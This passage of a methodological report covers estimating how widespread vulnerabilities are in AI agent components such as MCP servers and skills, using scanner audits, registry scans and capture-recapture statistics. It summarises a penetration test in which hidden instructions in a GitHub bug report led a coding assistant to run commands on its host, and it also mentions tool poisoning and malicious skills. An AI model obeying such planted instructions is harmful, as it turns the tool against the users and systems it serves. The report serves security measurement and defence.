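Firmis's shared telemetry would not be enough because it has only totals and no identifiers. SARIF, a standard format for code analysis results, would be suitable, and the scanners of Gandhi and colleagues and of Truong-Le and colleagues already produce reports in it.

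Someone also has to review random samples of both the flagged components and those the scanner passed. Suppose a scanner flags 500 of 10,000 components, and reviewers find real problems in 40 of 100 flagged components and 2 of 200 unflagged ones. That suggests 200 real cases among the flagged components and 95 among the unflagged, for a prevalence of about 3% and a sensitivity of 68%. These error rates come from the same population as the scans, so they don't have to be taken from a benchmark. But the estimate of 95 is based on only two cases, and by chance alone the true number could be anywhere from about 11 to 340. Most of any extra reviewing effort should therefore go to components that the scanner passed.

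The last item on the list determines the order of the corrections. Suppose that 1 in 12 shared scans has a finding, the sharing ratio is 2, and the scanner has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If people share more often because they have seen a finding, the analyst should correct first for selection, which gives 4.3%, and then for scanner error, which gives 3.0%. If they share more often because they have a real problem, such as an agent that has started deleting files, the analyst should correct for scanner error first and then for selection, which gives 4.2%.

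## Can scans of public registries and the open internet replace volunteers?

Researchers can download and scan every component in a public registry without asking users to take part, so the results don't depend on who volunteers. But these scans cover the components people publish rather than the ones they run, and the two groups can be very different.

A scan of all published MCP servers probably covers many that hardly anyone runs. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 78,302 likely MCP server projects from directories, package registries and code search. It also collected 9,200 entries from configuration files in public code repositories, each telling an agent to connect to a server. Of these entries, 5,975 matched a known server, giving 5,138 distinct pairs of repository and server, so at least 93% of the published servers appeared in no matched entry. The other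 3,225 entries (35%) matched no known public server, presumably because some of these servers are private, and probably also because some matches failed. Most configuration files are on private machines, so neither percentage applies to all use.

Directories also list dead projects. Across the marketplaces in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), only 8,656 of 17,630 entries (49.1%) were valid. Counting the invalid entries as free of vulnerabilities would roughly halve any estimate of prevalence. No single directory is complete, either. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three large directories and found only 862 servers listed in all three and 3,494 listed only in MCP.so.

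### A census of the MCP registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns associated with eight classes of weakness. It reported at least one high-severity finding for 1,599 of these 14,353 servers, or 11.14%.

Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any, to see how many were real. Overall precision was 56%, ranging from 93% for unpinned dependencies to 17% for command injection. An unpinned dependency is a package the server installs without specifying an exact version, which is visible in a single line. Command injection means an attacker's text runs as a command, which depends on what the rest of the program does with the text.

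Kraishan therefore multiplied the flagged share in each class by that class's own precision.

| High-severity weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network access without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Forwarding a caller's access token to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

The corrected shares add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan reports as roughly 7.6%. This sum counts a server with two of these weaknesses twice, but at most 24 flagged servers had findings in more than one of these classes. Multiplying 11.14% by the overall precision would give only about 6%, because findings in the most common class are correct more often than average.

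The 7.6% figure is probably too low because Kraishan measured precision for single findings but applied it to whole servers. A flagged server had about two findings per class on average, and a server with two doubtful findings is more likely to have a real flaw than a server with one.

Missed flaws could matter much more. Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had flagged nothing, found real problems in two, and treats this miss rate of 1.7% as small. But the rate is per file, and the scanner read an average of 19 files per repository. If 1.7% of files contained a missed flaw, independently of one another, about 27% of repositories would have at least one. Missed flaws probably cluster, which would lower that figure, and two cases are very little evidence. Still, at 0.5% of files, the low end of Kraishan's interval, the same calculation gives about 9% of repositories, which is more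 than 7.6%. Both missed flaws involved forwarded access tokens, a high-severity class.

Some real findings may also be out of an attacker's reach, such as a server that accepts connections from any network but runs on a laptop behind a firewall.

The scan found no tool poisoning, meaning hidden instructions in a tool's description. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.03% of servers have it, using all 14,353 as the denominator. However, the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 repositories, so the limit should be about 0.09%, and it covers only wording that the scanner's patterns recognize. Snyk did confirm prompt injection in tool descriptions on developers' machines. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two scanners differ and developers also run servers that are not in the registry.

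### The missing third, and changes after a scan

Kraishan had no code for 7,290 servers, a third of the registry. Of these, 4,453 had no usable link to a GitHub repository, and 2,548 linked to one that no longer existed. Nearly all the rest yielded no files the scanner could use. The first group probably includes commercial services whose owners keep their code private, and many servers in the second may be abandoned. There is little reason to expect either group to resemble the servers with public code.

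Kraishan left the missing servers out of the denominator instead of counting them as clean. If 7.6% is right for the scanned servers, prevalence in the whole registry could be anywhere from 5% (if no missing server is flawed) to 39% (if all are). This range is much narrower than the worst-case range for a scanner that reaches 1% of users, and it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to share. But it covers only published servers, each counted once.

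A scan also goes out of date. In 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, the description or destination had changed while the name and other identifiers stayed the same. The network address of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but users who had already installed the servers got no warning. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days.

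The registry does not record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool's behavior changes. Users may also be running a package from months ago rather than the code that was scanned. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding, so scan results tend to go out of date fastest for the servers with the most problems.

### Servers on the open internet

Scanning servers that are already running avoids some of these difficulties. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including certificate logs, package registries and databases of internet scans, to find MCP servers. Padilla's program then tried to open an MCP connection to each candidate and confirmed 640 servers over four rounds. Padilla ran a full set of tests on 414 of them, sending crafted requests and looking for unsafe responses, and verified 68 vulnerabilities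 by hand. One, in a document search server, let an attacker alter the underlying database query. The maintainer has since fixed it.

These 68 cases are much better evidence than a text pattern, because Padilla triggered the flaws on live systems. But dividing 68 by 414 would not give the share of vulnerable servers, since one server can have several vulnerabilities.

The 640 servers are also only about 3% of the more than 21,000 that Censys, a company that scans the internet, detected in May. Servers on unusual ports or with self-signed certificates are harder to find, so the 3% is not a random sample. Internet scans cannot reach servers that run locally, because the agent starts them on the user's machine and exchanges messages with them directly. Padilla notes that local servers may be the majority of all MCP servers.

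Protected servers were also more likely to be left out of the tests. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access through a login, but did not test servers that answered the opening request with an authentication error. This removed many of the best-protected servers and raised the percentage. A server without OAuth may still require another credential, such as a password or key. In the third round, only 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) exposed tools without asking for any credential.

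Padilla's automated tests flagged tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers (11%), whereas Kraishan found none in the registry. The populations differ, but false alarms and different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Padilla has not measured the precision of the individual tests.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were missing three days later, which Padilla attributes to short-lived deployments. But in the three days before July 21, the number of confirmed servers had more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. The scanning itself probably caused some of both the rise and the losses. If servers do come and go this fast, far more will be vulnerable at some point during a month than on any single day.

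### What other scans counted

Other scans of public components and products give figures from under 1% to 98%. For its ToxicSkills study, Snyk (2026) scanned skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skills.sh. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers two others, skills.rest and skillsmp. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose moderately popular skills from skillsmp and ClawHub. The security company ESET ran a much larger scan, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*.

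In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI models to search about 19,000 MCP server repositories. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* covers the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which scores whole agent products.

| Source | Unit | Condition | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Any issue | 36.82% |
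| Snyk | The same skills | A critical issue | 13.4% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | A vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | A powerful capability, such as running commands | About 70% |
| Pandey and colleagues | The same skills | Serious exposure | About 25% |
| Pandey and colleagues | The same skills | Signs of malicious intent | About 5% |
| Expert Insights on ESET | 900,000 skills | Suspicious | 2.8% |
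| Expert Insights on ESET | The same skills | Malicious | 0.3% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 findings | Exploitable, after manual review | 4.1% |
| Help Net Security on AIRQ | 100 agent products | Private data, untrusted content and outbound actions | 98% |

Pandey and colleagues' three rows describe the same skills, so the drop from 70% to 5% comes only from the definition. Similarly, Snyk's 36.82% includes skills that fetch outside content such as web pages, which is often their whole purpose. Snyk rates only hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads as critical.

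Snyk's original post reported hardcoded passwords or keys in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, but *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account of the same research by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports them in 34 skills, or 0.7%. The original figure may have been a copying error, since it is identical to the one for suspicious downloads. Xiong and Zhang report that ClawHub's listings nearly doubled between March and June, so Snyk's February scan also covers only a small part of what users can install now.

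Oliveira and Fiser estimated that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories were vulnerable, but they calculated this by applying a percentage of findings to repositories. Their first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass left just over 15,000. From a random sample of 2,287 of these, a different model kept 438, and manual review confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample. Applying that rate to the 15,000 findings gives about 610 exploitable vulnerabilities. The 93 confirmed ones were in just 68 repositories, so the 610 would be in at most about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the 19,000.

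However, nobody manually reviewed the 1,849 findings that the last model rejected. If that model caught only 60% of the real vulnerabilities, as in Oliveira and Fiser's most pessimistic case, the limit rises to 3.9%, close to their published 4%. They also did not count missing authentication as a vulnerability, because most MCP servers lack it. Under the same rule, Kraishan's 7.6% would fall to about 0.7%.

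AIRQ's 98% counts products that meet three conditions, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in them. An ordinary email assistant meets all three because it has to read private messages, accept text from strangers and send replies. The "11%" in the headline is the share of products that combine a large attack surface with strong defenses, so it excludes products with strong defenses and a small attack surface. The 100 products are not a random sample, and each counts once, however many people use it.

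### From components to users

Snyk's original post says that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. This would be true if people picked skills at random from the registry. If each user picked k skills this way and a fraction p of skills were flawed, the share of users with at least one flawed skill would again be 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In Snyk's data, developers who had any skills averaged 18 each. With Snyk's rate of 13.4%, the formula gives 1 − 0.866^18, or about 92% of these developers. With the 2.7% that Gandhi and colleagues found among skills from popular repositories, it gives 39%. Among all developers, including those without skills, the shares would be about 21% and 9%.

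These results depend heavily on the assumption that users choose skills independently and at random. The last three rows of this table replace that assumption with invented alternatives, while keeping the same share of flawed skills in the registry and the same average number of skills per user.

| Assumption | If 2.7% of skills are flawed | If 13.4% are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every user has 18 independently chosen skills | 39% of users | 92% of users |
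| Half of users have 2 skills and half have 34 | 33% | 62% |
| Installed skills are half as likely to be flawed as published ones | 22% | 71% |
| Each user has six skills from each of three publishers, whose skills are either all flawed or all sound | 8% | 35% |

The number of skills per user varies widely, and Snyk found 135 on one machine. A user with that many almost certainly has a flawed one already, so further skills add little to the share of users affected.

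Downloads are also concentrated. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 46.93% of all downloads. The formula may therefore greatly underestimate how many users are affected if a few popular skills are flawed, or greatly overestimate it if the flawed skills are mostly ones that nobody installs. In a hypothetical registry where 27 of 1,000 skills are flawed, user prevalence would be at least 50% if half of all users had installed the same flawed skill.

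Popular components may be somewhat safer. Kraishan's scanner raised high-severity findings for 7.5% of servers in the top tenth by GitHub stars, compared with 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth, but the share rose and fell in between. Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, partly because Snyk had tuned them to avoid false alarms on widely adopted skills.

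Flaws in skills are less independent when the skills come from the same publisher. One publisher accounted for 266 of the 6,309 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample, and Snyk traced more than 40 malicious skills with the same pattern to a single account. Someone who installs several skills from one careless author gets several flaws, so a given number of flawed installations affects fewer people than it would if the flaws were independent.

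The estimate can also be wrong when many people have the same skills installed. If a company puts the same 18 skills on every machine, either all its developers have a flawed skill or none do. The expected share of users with a flawed skill might still be 39%, but the actual share could be far from that if a few large employers account for most users, or if people everywhere copy one popular starter set.

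Weighting each component by how many people have installed it would be an obvious improvement, but the data for this are poor. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download counts. Those counts leave out servers that someone else hosts and can include repeat downloads when a developer sets up new machines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that people can inflate download numbers, and that some malicious skills had many downloads before they were removed.

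Even perfect installation counts would give only the share of installations that are flawed. To estimate the share of users affected, researchers also need to know which components are on the same machine. They could ask a random sample of users to list their installed components and versions, then look up each one in the results of a registry scan, though private components would not appear there. Users might share such a list more readily than a security report, although it would still reveal some of the systems they use.

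### Do private agents resemble public ones?

Companies build many agents that never appear in a registry. Their developers may review code more carefully than hobbyists do, but fewer outsiders can look for mistakes. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two proprietary agent products that their team at IBM Research tried to break into in 2025. The team had access to one product's code.

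The first product was an assistant that investigates bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers hid instructions in a bug report where a human reader would not see them. When the repository's owner asked the assistant to handle the report, the instructions could make it run commands on its host system. The second product let customers build their own agents. The testers gained access to the hosting environment, which contained sensitive files and kept data from earlier sessions. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that these products had weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents, despite stricter development and review.

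This is good evidence that private agents can have the same kinds of flaws, but it gives hardly any information about how often they do. Even if only a quarter of proprietary systems had such flaws, two chosen at random would both have them one time in sixteen. These two were not a random sample, and teams are more likely to write about tests that find flaws.

Private agents do reuse public components. Snyk reports that three-quarters of the components in its customers' AI systems come from outside the organization, so registry scans could help many companies check what they have borrowed. But the flaws in the two IBM cases came largely from how the products were put together, including what the agents could run and how poorly the hosting systems were isolated, so scanning each public component would probably have missed them.

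## Can overlap between lists show how much was missed?

Every scan and penetration test misses some flaws. When two incomplete lists cover the same population, their overlap gives a clue to how much both missed. If two teams search separately, the more their findings overlap, the fewer flaws probably remain undiscovered. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total number of flaws. Biologists first used the method for fish and ducks, marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked ones turned up in the next.

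### Two lists

Suppose two teams test the same set of agents for exploitable vulnerabilities. Team A finds 30 and Team B finds 24, and 12 vulnerabilities are on both lists. (All numbers for these two teams, here and below, are invented.) Team A has found half of the vulnerabilities on Team B's list. If the two searches had nothing to do with each other, Team A has probably found about half of all the vulnerabilities, so there are about 60. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap and N for the total,

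m/n₂ = n₁/N, so N = n₁ × n₂/m.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The teams found 42 distinct vulnerabilities between them, so an estimate of 60 implies that they missed 18.

A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. With 3 shared vulnerabilities instead of 12 it would be 240, and with none the formula would divide by zero. An unluckily small m raises the estimate by more than an unluckily large m lowers it, so the formula gives too high a figure on average. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias:

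N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The estimate is 58.6 when the lists share 12 vulnerabilities and 193 when they share 3. With no overlap it is 774, a number that depends only on how long the lists are. Even with 12 shared vulnerabilities, the usual 95% interval runs from about 42 to 75, so the teams might have found everything or little more than half.

### When the estimate is too high or too low

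*The Capture-Recapture Method in Epidemiology* lists six conditions for using the method. Every listed case must be real and belong to the period and place being studied. The population must be closed, meaning no cases enter or leave it between the lists. Analysts must match cases across lists correctly. The lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on any given list.

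In each row of this table there are really 60 vulnerabilities.

| What goes wrong | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 |
| Vendors fix half of Team A's findings before Team B starts | 90 |
| Analysts overlook 3 of the 12 matches | 80 |
| Analysts wrongly match 3 pairs of different vulnerabilities | 48 |
| Each team adds 10 false alarms, none of them shared | 113 |
| Team B is twice as likely to find a vulnerability if Team A found it | 45 |
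| Team B is half as likely to find a vulnerability if Team A found it | 90 |
| Each team finds 80% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half | 37 |

The second row is a problem for security research because responsible teams report what they find and responsible vendors fix it. Fixing the vulnerabilities Team A reported removes the ones Team B could have found again. Fixes unrelated to Team A's list would not distort the estimate, since they would remove the same fraction of listed and unlisted vulnerabilities.

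Matching depends on what counts as the same vulnerability. Gandhi and colleagues merged findings that concerned the same operation, but another team could reasonably have used a different rule.

False alarms usually make the estimate too high, because they lengthen the lists but rarely appear on more than one. However, if two scanners misread the same harmless text, the false alarm appears on both lists and counts as a real case that both scanners caught.

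Dependence between lists can be positive or negative. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives a common reason for positive dependence: the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other databases. In the extreme case, Team B would copy Team A's whole list into its own. The estimate would then be 42, the number of vulnerabilities already found, and the search would look complete.

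The error in the last row of the table can arise even if the teams have no contact. Both find the easy vulnerabilities, so the overlap is large, and the hard ones have little effect on the calculation. One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each kind of vulnerability. Here that would give the right answer, 30 easy and 30 hard, if the overlaps came out exactly as expected. But the expected overlap among the hard ones is only 0.3, so in most such tests the teams would have no hard vulnerabilities in common, and the number of hard ones could not be estimated this way.

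### The dependence that the data cannot show

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, give a version of the two-list formula that allows for dependence. Let φ be Team B's chance of finding a vulnerability that Team A found, divided by its chance of finding one that Team A missed. Team B found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. Its chance with the others was therefore 40%/φ, and since it found 12 of those, there must be 12 ÷ (0.4/φ) = 30φ of them. The total is

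N = 30 + 30φ.

If φ is 1, the lists are independent and the total is 60. If φ is 2, the total is 90, and if φ is 4, it is 150. The data show only that φ is at least 0.4, because the total can't be less than the 42 vulnerabilities already found.

Zhang and colleagues show that every permitted value of φ fits the three observed counts equally well. Estimating φ would require knowing how many vulnerabilities neither team found, which is what the analyst is trying to work out. Longer lists would narrow the interval for a given φ but would not make any value of φ more likely than another. The same is true of the sharing ratio in volunteer scans.

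### Three or more lists

A third list allows some dependence between pairs of lists. The standard tool is a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the expected number of cases in each combination of lists:

log(expected count) = α + β₁i + β₂j + β₃k + γ₁₂ij + γ₁₃ik + γ₂₃jk + δijk.

Here i, j and k are 1 for cases on the first, second and third list, and 0 otherwise. The β terms describe how many cases each list catches, the γ terms describe dependence within pairs of lists, and δ is a three-way term. For cases on no list, every term except α is zero, so estimating α gives the missing count.

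There are eight unknowns and only seven observed counts, so one unknown has to go. By convention analysts set δ to zero. The missing count is then

With three lists, one estimate of the number of vulnerabilities missed by all of them is (number on all three × number on the first only × number on the second only × number on the third only) / (the three counts for exactly two lists, multiplied together).

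*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains what this convention assumes. Among cases on the third list, an analyst can calculate the odds ratio between the first two lists, which measures how strongly appearing on one is associated with appearing on the other. Setting δ to zero assumes that the same odds ratio holds among cases that are not on the third list. An analyst can at least consider whether that is plausible. With four lists, the assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, which hardly anyone has an intuition for.

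Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much an estimate depends on the assumption about how the lists are related, using four lists of civilian casualties in the Kosovo war that together record 4,400 people. Assuming no four-way interaction among the lists, the estimated total is 16,941. Assuming instead that two of the lists, from interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent of each other, it is 9,691. The researchers prefer the second figure because the two organizations interviewed refugees in similar areas and made no overt effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. But Human Rights Watch chose regions partly from reports of abuses, which could have led both organizations to the same cases. If casualties missing from the Human Rights Watch list had 30% lower odds of appearing on the American Bar Association list, the estimate would rise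 to 12,942. The researchers advise against publishing an estimate when no assumption can be justified from the context.

Adding more lists doesn't remove the difficulty. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two main ways around it: measuring every characteristic that affects capture, or collecting several lists and dropping the highest-order interaction term between them. Neither works if the lists depend on each other in ways that can't be corrected.

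### The dispute in epidemiology

In 1995 the International Working Group for Disease Monitoring and Forecasting published two reviews of capture-recapture, one on its history and theory and one on its applications to human diseases. The method appealed to epidemiologists because ordinary surveys miss many of the people health services most need to count, such as drug users and the homeless. They already knew that lists of patients are rarely independent, for instance because doctors refer patients to particular hospitals. Log-linear models seemed the most flexible way to deal with this dependence.

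Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed how badly the remedy can fail when one source passes people, whom they call "precaptured", to another. The ecological equivalent would be to move some fish from the first net straight into the second catch. Those fish would give no information about how many others are in the lake.

The main example uses three lists of people in England with a heroin or crack cocaine problem in 2009–10: people in treatment, people arrested for drug possession and people on probation. Together the lists contain 192,551 people. Courts and police refer some people to treatment, and an arrest can lead to probation. Four models fit the observed counts perfectly.

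| Assumption | Estimated total |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| No three-way term | 927,000 |

An analyst who followed the usual convention would choose the last model, which implies that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack. That is more than three times the published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting conventional estimate to 1.6 million.

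Jones and colleagues also simulated two populations of 200,000 with known referrals. The conventional model gave estimates of 173,800 for the first and 306,500 for the second, and neither 95% interval contained the true figure. For the second population, none of the four models that fit the data perfectly came close enough either. A model that described the actual referrals gave 199,800, but they could write it only because they had created the data.

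Many researchers choose among models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes extra terms. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is misleading here because the criterion compares how well the models fit the cases on at least one list, and those cases contain no information about the dependence that determines the missing count. Log-linear models also skip many possible answers. For the second simulated population, none of them gives a total between 310,000 and 860,000, although every number in that range is equally consistent with the data. Someone who tried all the models might wrongly conclude that the data rule out those totals.

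The critics are right about the mathematics, and the statistician Richard Cormack had already called leaving out the highest term an "act of faith". It is still unclear how often researchers know enough about their sources to justify a different assumption. Jones and colleagues would keep the method, but they recommend choosing sources that are related in simple ways, recording when and how each case reached each list, and asking experts about referrals before fitting any model.

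Referrals between lists are probably common for agent vulnerabilities. One scanner company may report a malicious skill, and another may add it to its own rules the next day. Incident databases have a similar problem when they draw on the same news story.

### A lower bound

Chao's lower bound avoids choosing a dependence model by settling for a minimum. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives it as

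N ≥ n + f₁²/(2f₂),

where n is the number of distinct cases found, f₁ the number on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two. Suppose ten equally skilled teams find 60 vulnerabilities, of which 20 are on one list and 10 on two. The bound is 60 + 400/20 = 80. With a limited number of lists, k, one multiplies the second term by (k − 1)/k, which here brings it down to 78.

If every vulnerability were equally hard to find, 78 would be an estimate of the total. When some are harder to find than others, the true total is higher, because the hard ones make up a larger share of what nobody found. According to *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016), the true total can then be far above the bound, which uses only the cases seen once or twice.

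Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of cases whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, leaving out those that are nearly impossible to find. For agents, that could be the number of vulnerabilities that a competent team would have at least a 5% chance of finding. This is less ambitious than estimating the number of all vulnerabilities, but perhaps more useful, since a flaw that no competent team is likely to find is also harder for attackers to find.

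### Three scanners on ClawHub

Several scanners examine the same skills on ClawHub, so the registry seems ideal for capture-recapture. Koc and colleagues released results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills, taken from the registry on May 31, 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious.

| Flagged by | Skills |
| --- | --- |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 |
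| Static analysis only | 805 |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 |
| All three | 468 |
| None | 31,853 |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434, with 586 flagged by both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from this pair is 5,225 × 4,434/586, or about 39,500.

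For all three lists without a three-way term, the calculation starts with the skills that SkillSpector flagged. Among these, the odds ratio between VirusTotal and static analysis is

(468 × 26,527)/(2,818 × 3,043) = 1.45.

If the same odds ratio holds among skills that SkillSpector did not flag, the missing count is 1.45 × 1,821 × 805/118, or about 18,000. Adding the 35,600 flagged skills gives about 53,600.

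The table below also includes the three other models that Jones and colleagues applied to the drug data. All three fit the ClawHub counts perfectly, as does the model without a three-way term.

| Assumption | Estimate | Share of registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal and static analysis are independent | 39,500 | 59% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector are independent | 41,500 | 62% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector are independent | 52,200 | 77% |
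| Static analysis and SkillSpector are independent among skills VirusTotal did not flag | 42,600 | 63% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis are independent among skills SkillSpector did not flag | 48,000 | 71% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector are independent among skills static analysis did not flag | 52,700 | 78% |
| No three-way term | 53,600 | 79% |

None of these estimates is an estimate of vulnerable skills, so the last row does not show that 79% of public skills are vulnerable. That holds even though the random error is modest, with a rough 95% interval of 50,000 to 58,000, and the estimates agree with one another much better than those for English drug users.

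One reason is false alarms. If two scanners flagged skills at random, each would flag the same share of the other's flagged skills as of the whole registry. The Lincoln–Petersen formula would then return the size of the registry, even if every skill were safe. Each pairwise estimate, as a share of the registry, equals the overlap expected by chance divided by the actual overlap. By chance, VirusTotal and static analysis would have about 343 flagged skills in common. They had 586 in common, so their estimate is 343/586, or 59% of the registry, as shown in the first row. The other two pairs also overlap only somewhat more than chance would predict, so their estimates are high too.

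When the lists mix real findings with false alarms, the estimate falls in between. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 500 are vulnerable, and two scanners each catch 60% of those, independently. Without false alarms, the formula correctly gives 500. If each scanner also flags 1% of the other 9,500 skills at random, the estimate rises to about 860, and at 10%, it rises to about 5,700. Xiong and Zhang's audit of the ClawHub scanners then in use found false-alarm rates of about 5% to 19%.

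The scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in files. Static analysis searches for code and text patterns, such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities for risks such as excessive permissions. Only about a fifth of the released entries include any file besides the instructions, so VirusTotal often has little to examine. Of the 206 skills that the registry's automated review rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14.

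Such specialization can make the estimate far too high even when scanners make no mistakes. Suppose one scanner finds all 100 skills with malware, another finds all 100 with excessive permissions, and 5 skills have both problems. Together they have found all 195 skills with a problem, but the formula gives 100 × 100/5 = 2,000.

Chao's lower bound fails more visibly, because it exceeds the 67,453 skills in the registry. On these data it is about 106,700, or 83,000 after the correction for having only three lists. The bound requires lists that catch cases at similar rates. SkillSpector flagged 49% of skills, while the other two scanners flagged 8% and 7%, so most of the skills on exactly one list are there because SkillSpector flags so many.

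Koc and colleagues deliberately make no claim about prevalence. The table does support their conclusion that a registry relying on any one of these scanners would miss most of what the other two flag, or at least a large part of it if that scanner is SkillSpector. The table doesn't show how much of that is worth catching.

### Software inspections

Software engineers have tried capture-recapture under better conditions than opt-in reporting offers. In an inspection, several people read the same document and list its defects, so the set of defects is fixed and someone can check each finding. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates this use of the method to 1992. It found that most later studies evaluated the capture-recapture models, and called for more practical experience with them.

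*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several models on inspections of requirements documents. The simplest model assumed that all inspectors were equally good and all defects equally hard to find. Others allowed inspectors to differ in ability, defects to differ in difficulty, or both. The models generally estimated too few defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

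A jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, was the best choice in their comparison. Its basic form takes the number of distinct defects found by k inspectors and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of them found. For example, if four inspectors find 20 distinct defects and 8 of these are on only one person's list, the estimated total is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26.

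If the models always underestimated by a similar amount, one could scale up the results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam proposed such a correction, based on earlier experience, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. Briand and colleagues also tried calibrating their models on past inspections, but found theoretical limits to the approach, which their data confirmed. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* gives a stronger reason to doubt a fixed correction. For requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second. They were still useful for deciding whether a document needed another inspection, which is easier than estimating prevalence because a rough answer is often enough.

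### Rediscovered vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is also recaptured when a second person finds it independently. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a 2015 proposal by the security researcher Dan Geer to use such recaptures to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. One team reviews the code, but nobody fixes what it finds. A second team then tests the same software, and the estimate is based on the overlap between their findings. Leaving the first team's findings unfixed lets the second team find them again, but it also leaves known vulnerabilities open in the meantime. The method also works only while the code stays the same. If developers change it quickly, they may add vulnerabilities faster than anyone can count them.

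A related method is to plant vulnerabilities and see how many the testers find. If testers find 35 of 50 planted vulnerabilities and 14 real ones, their detection rate of 70% suggests there are 20 real ones in all. This estimate will be too low if the planted vulnerabilities are easier to find than the real ones, which seems likely when the people planting them know what testers usually look for.

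Rediscovery rates from ordinary research are harder to interpret. Suppose a company privately holds 200 vulnerabilities in some products, and outsiders find 500 in the same products over a year, including 20 of the 200. The rediscovery rate is 10%, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 5,000. But researchers often use the same tools and turn to the same product after a publicized attack, which makes rediscovery more common and the estimate too low. A database that discards duplicate reports hides some rediscoveries, which makes the estimate too high. The rate also grows with the length of the period, so rates for one year and five years aren't comparable.

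There may be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that undiscovered vulnerabilities may be unlimited in practice. If so, a capture-recapture estimate can at best show how many vulnerabilities particular methods can find. Prevalence is safer to estimate because it counts affected agents rather than vulnerabilities, and that count cannot exceed the number of agents, however many flaws each one has.

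### Agent data that could support an estimate

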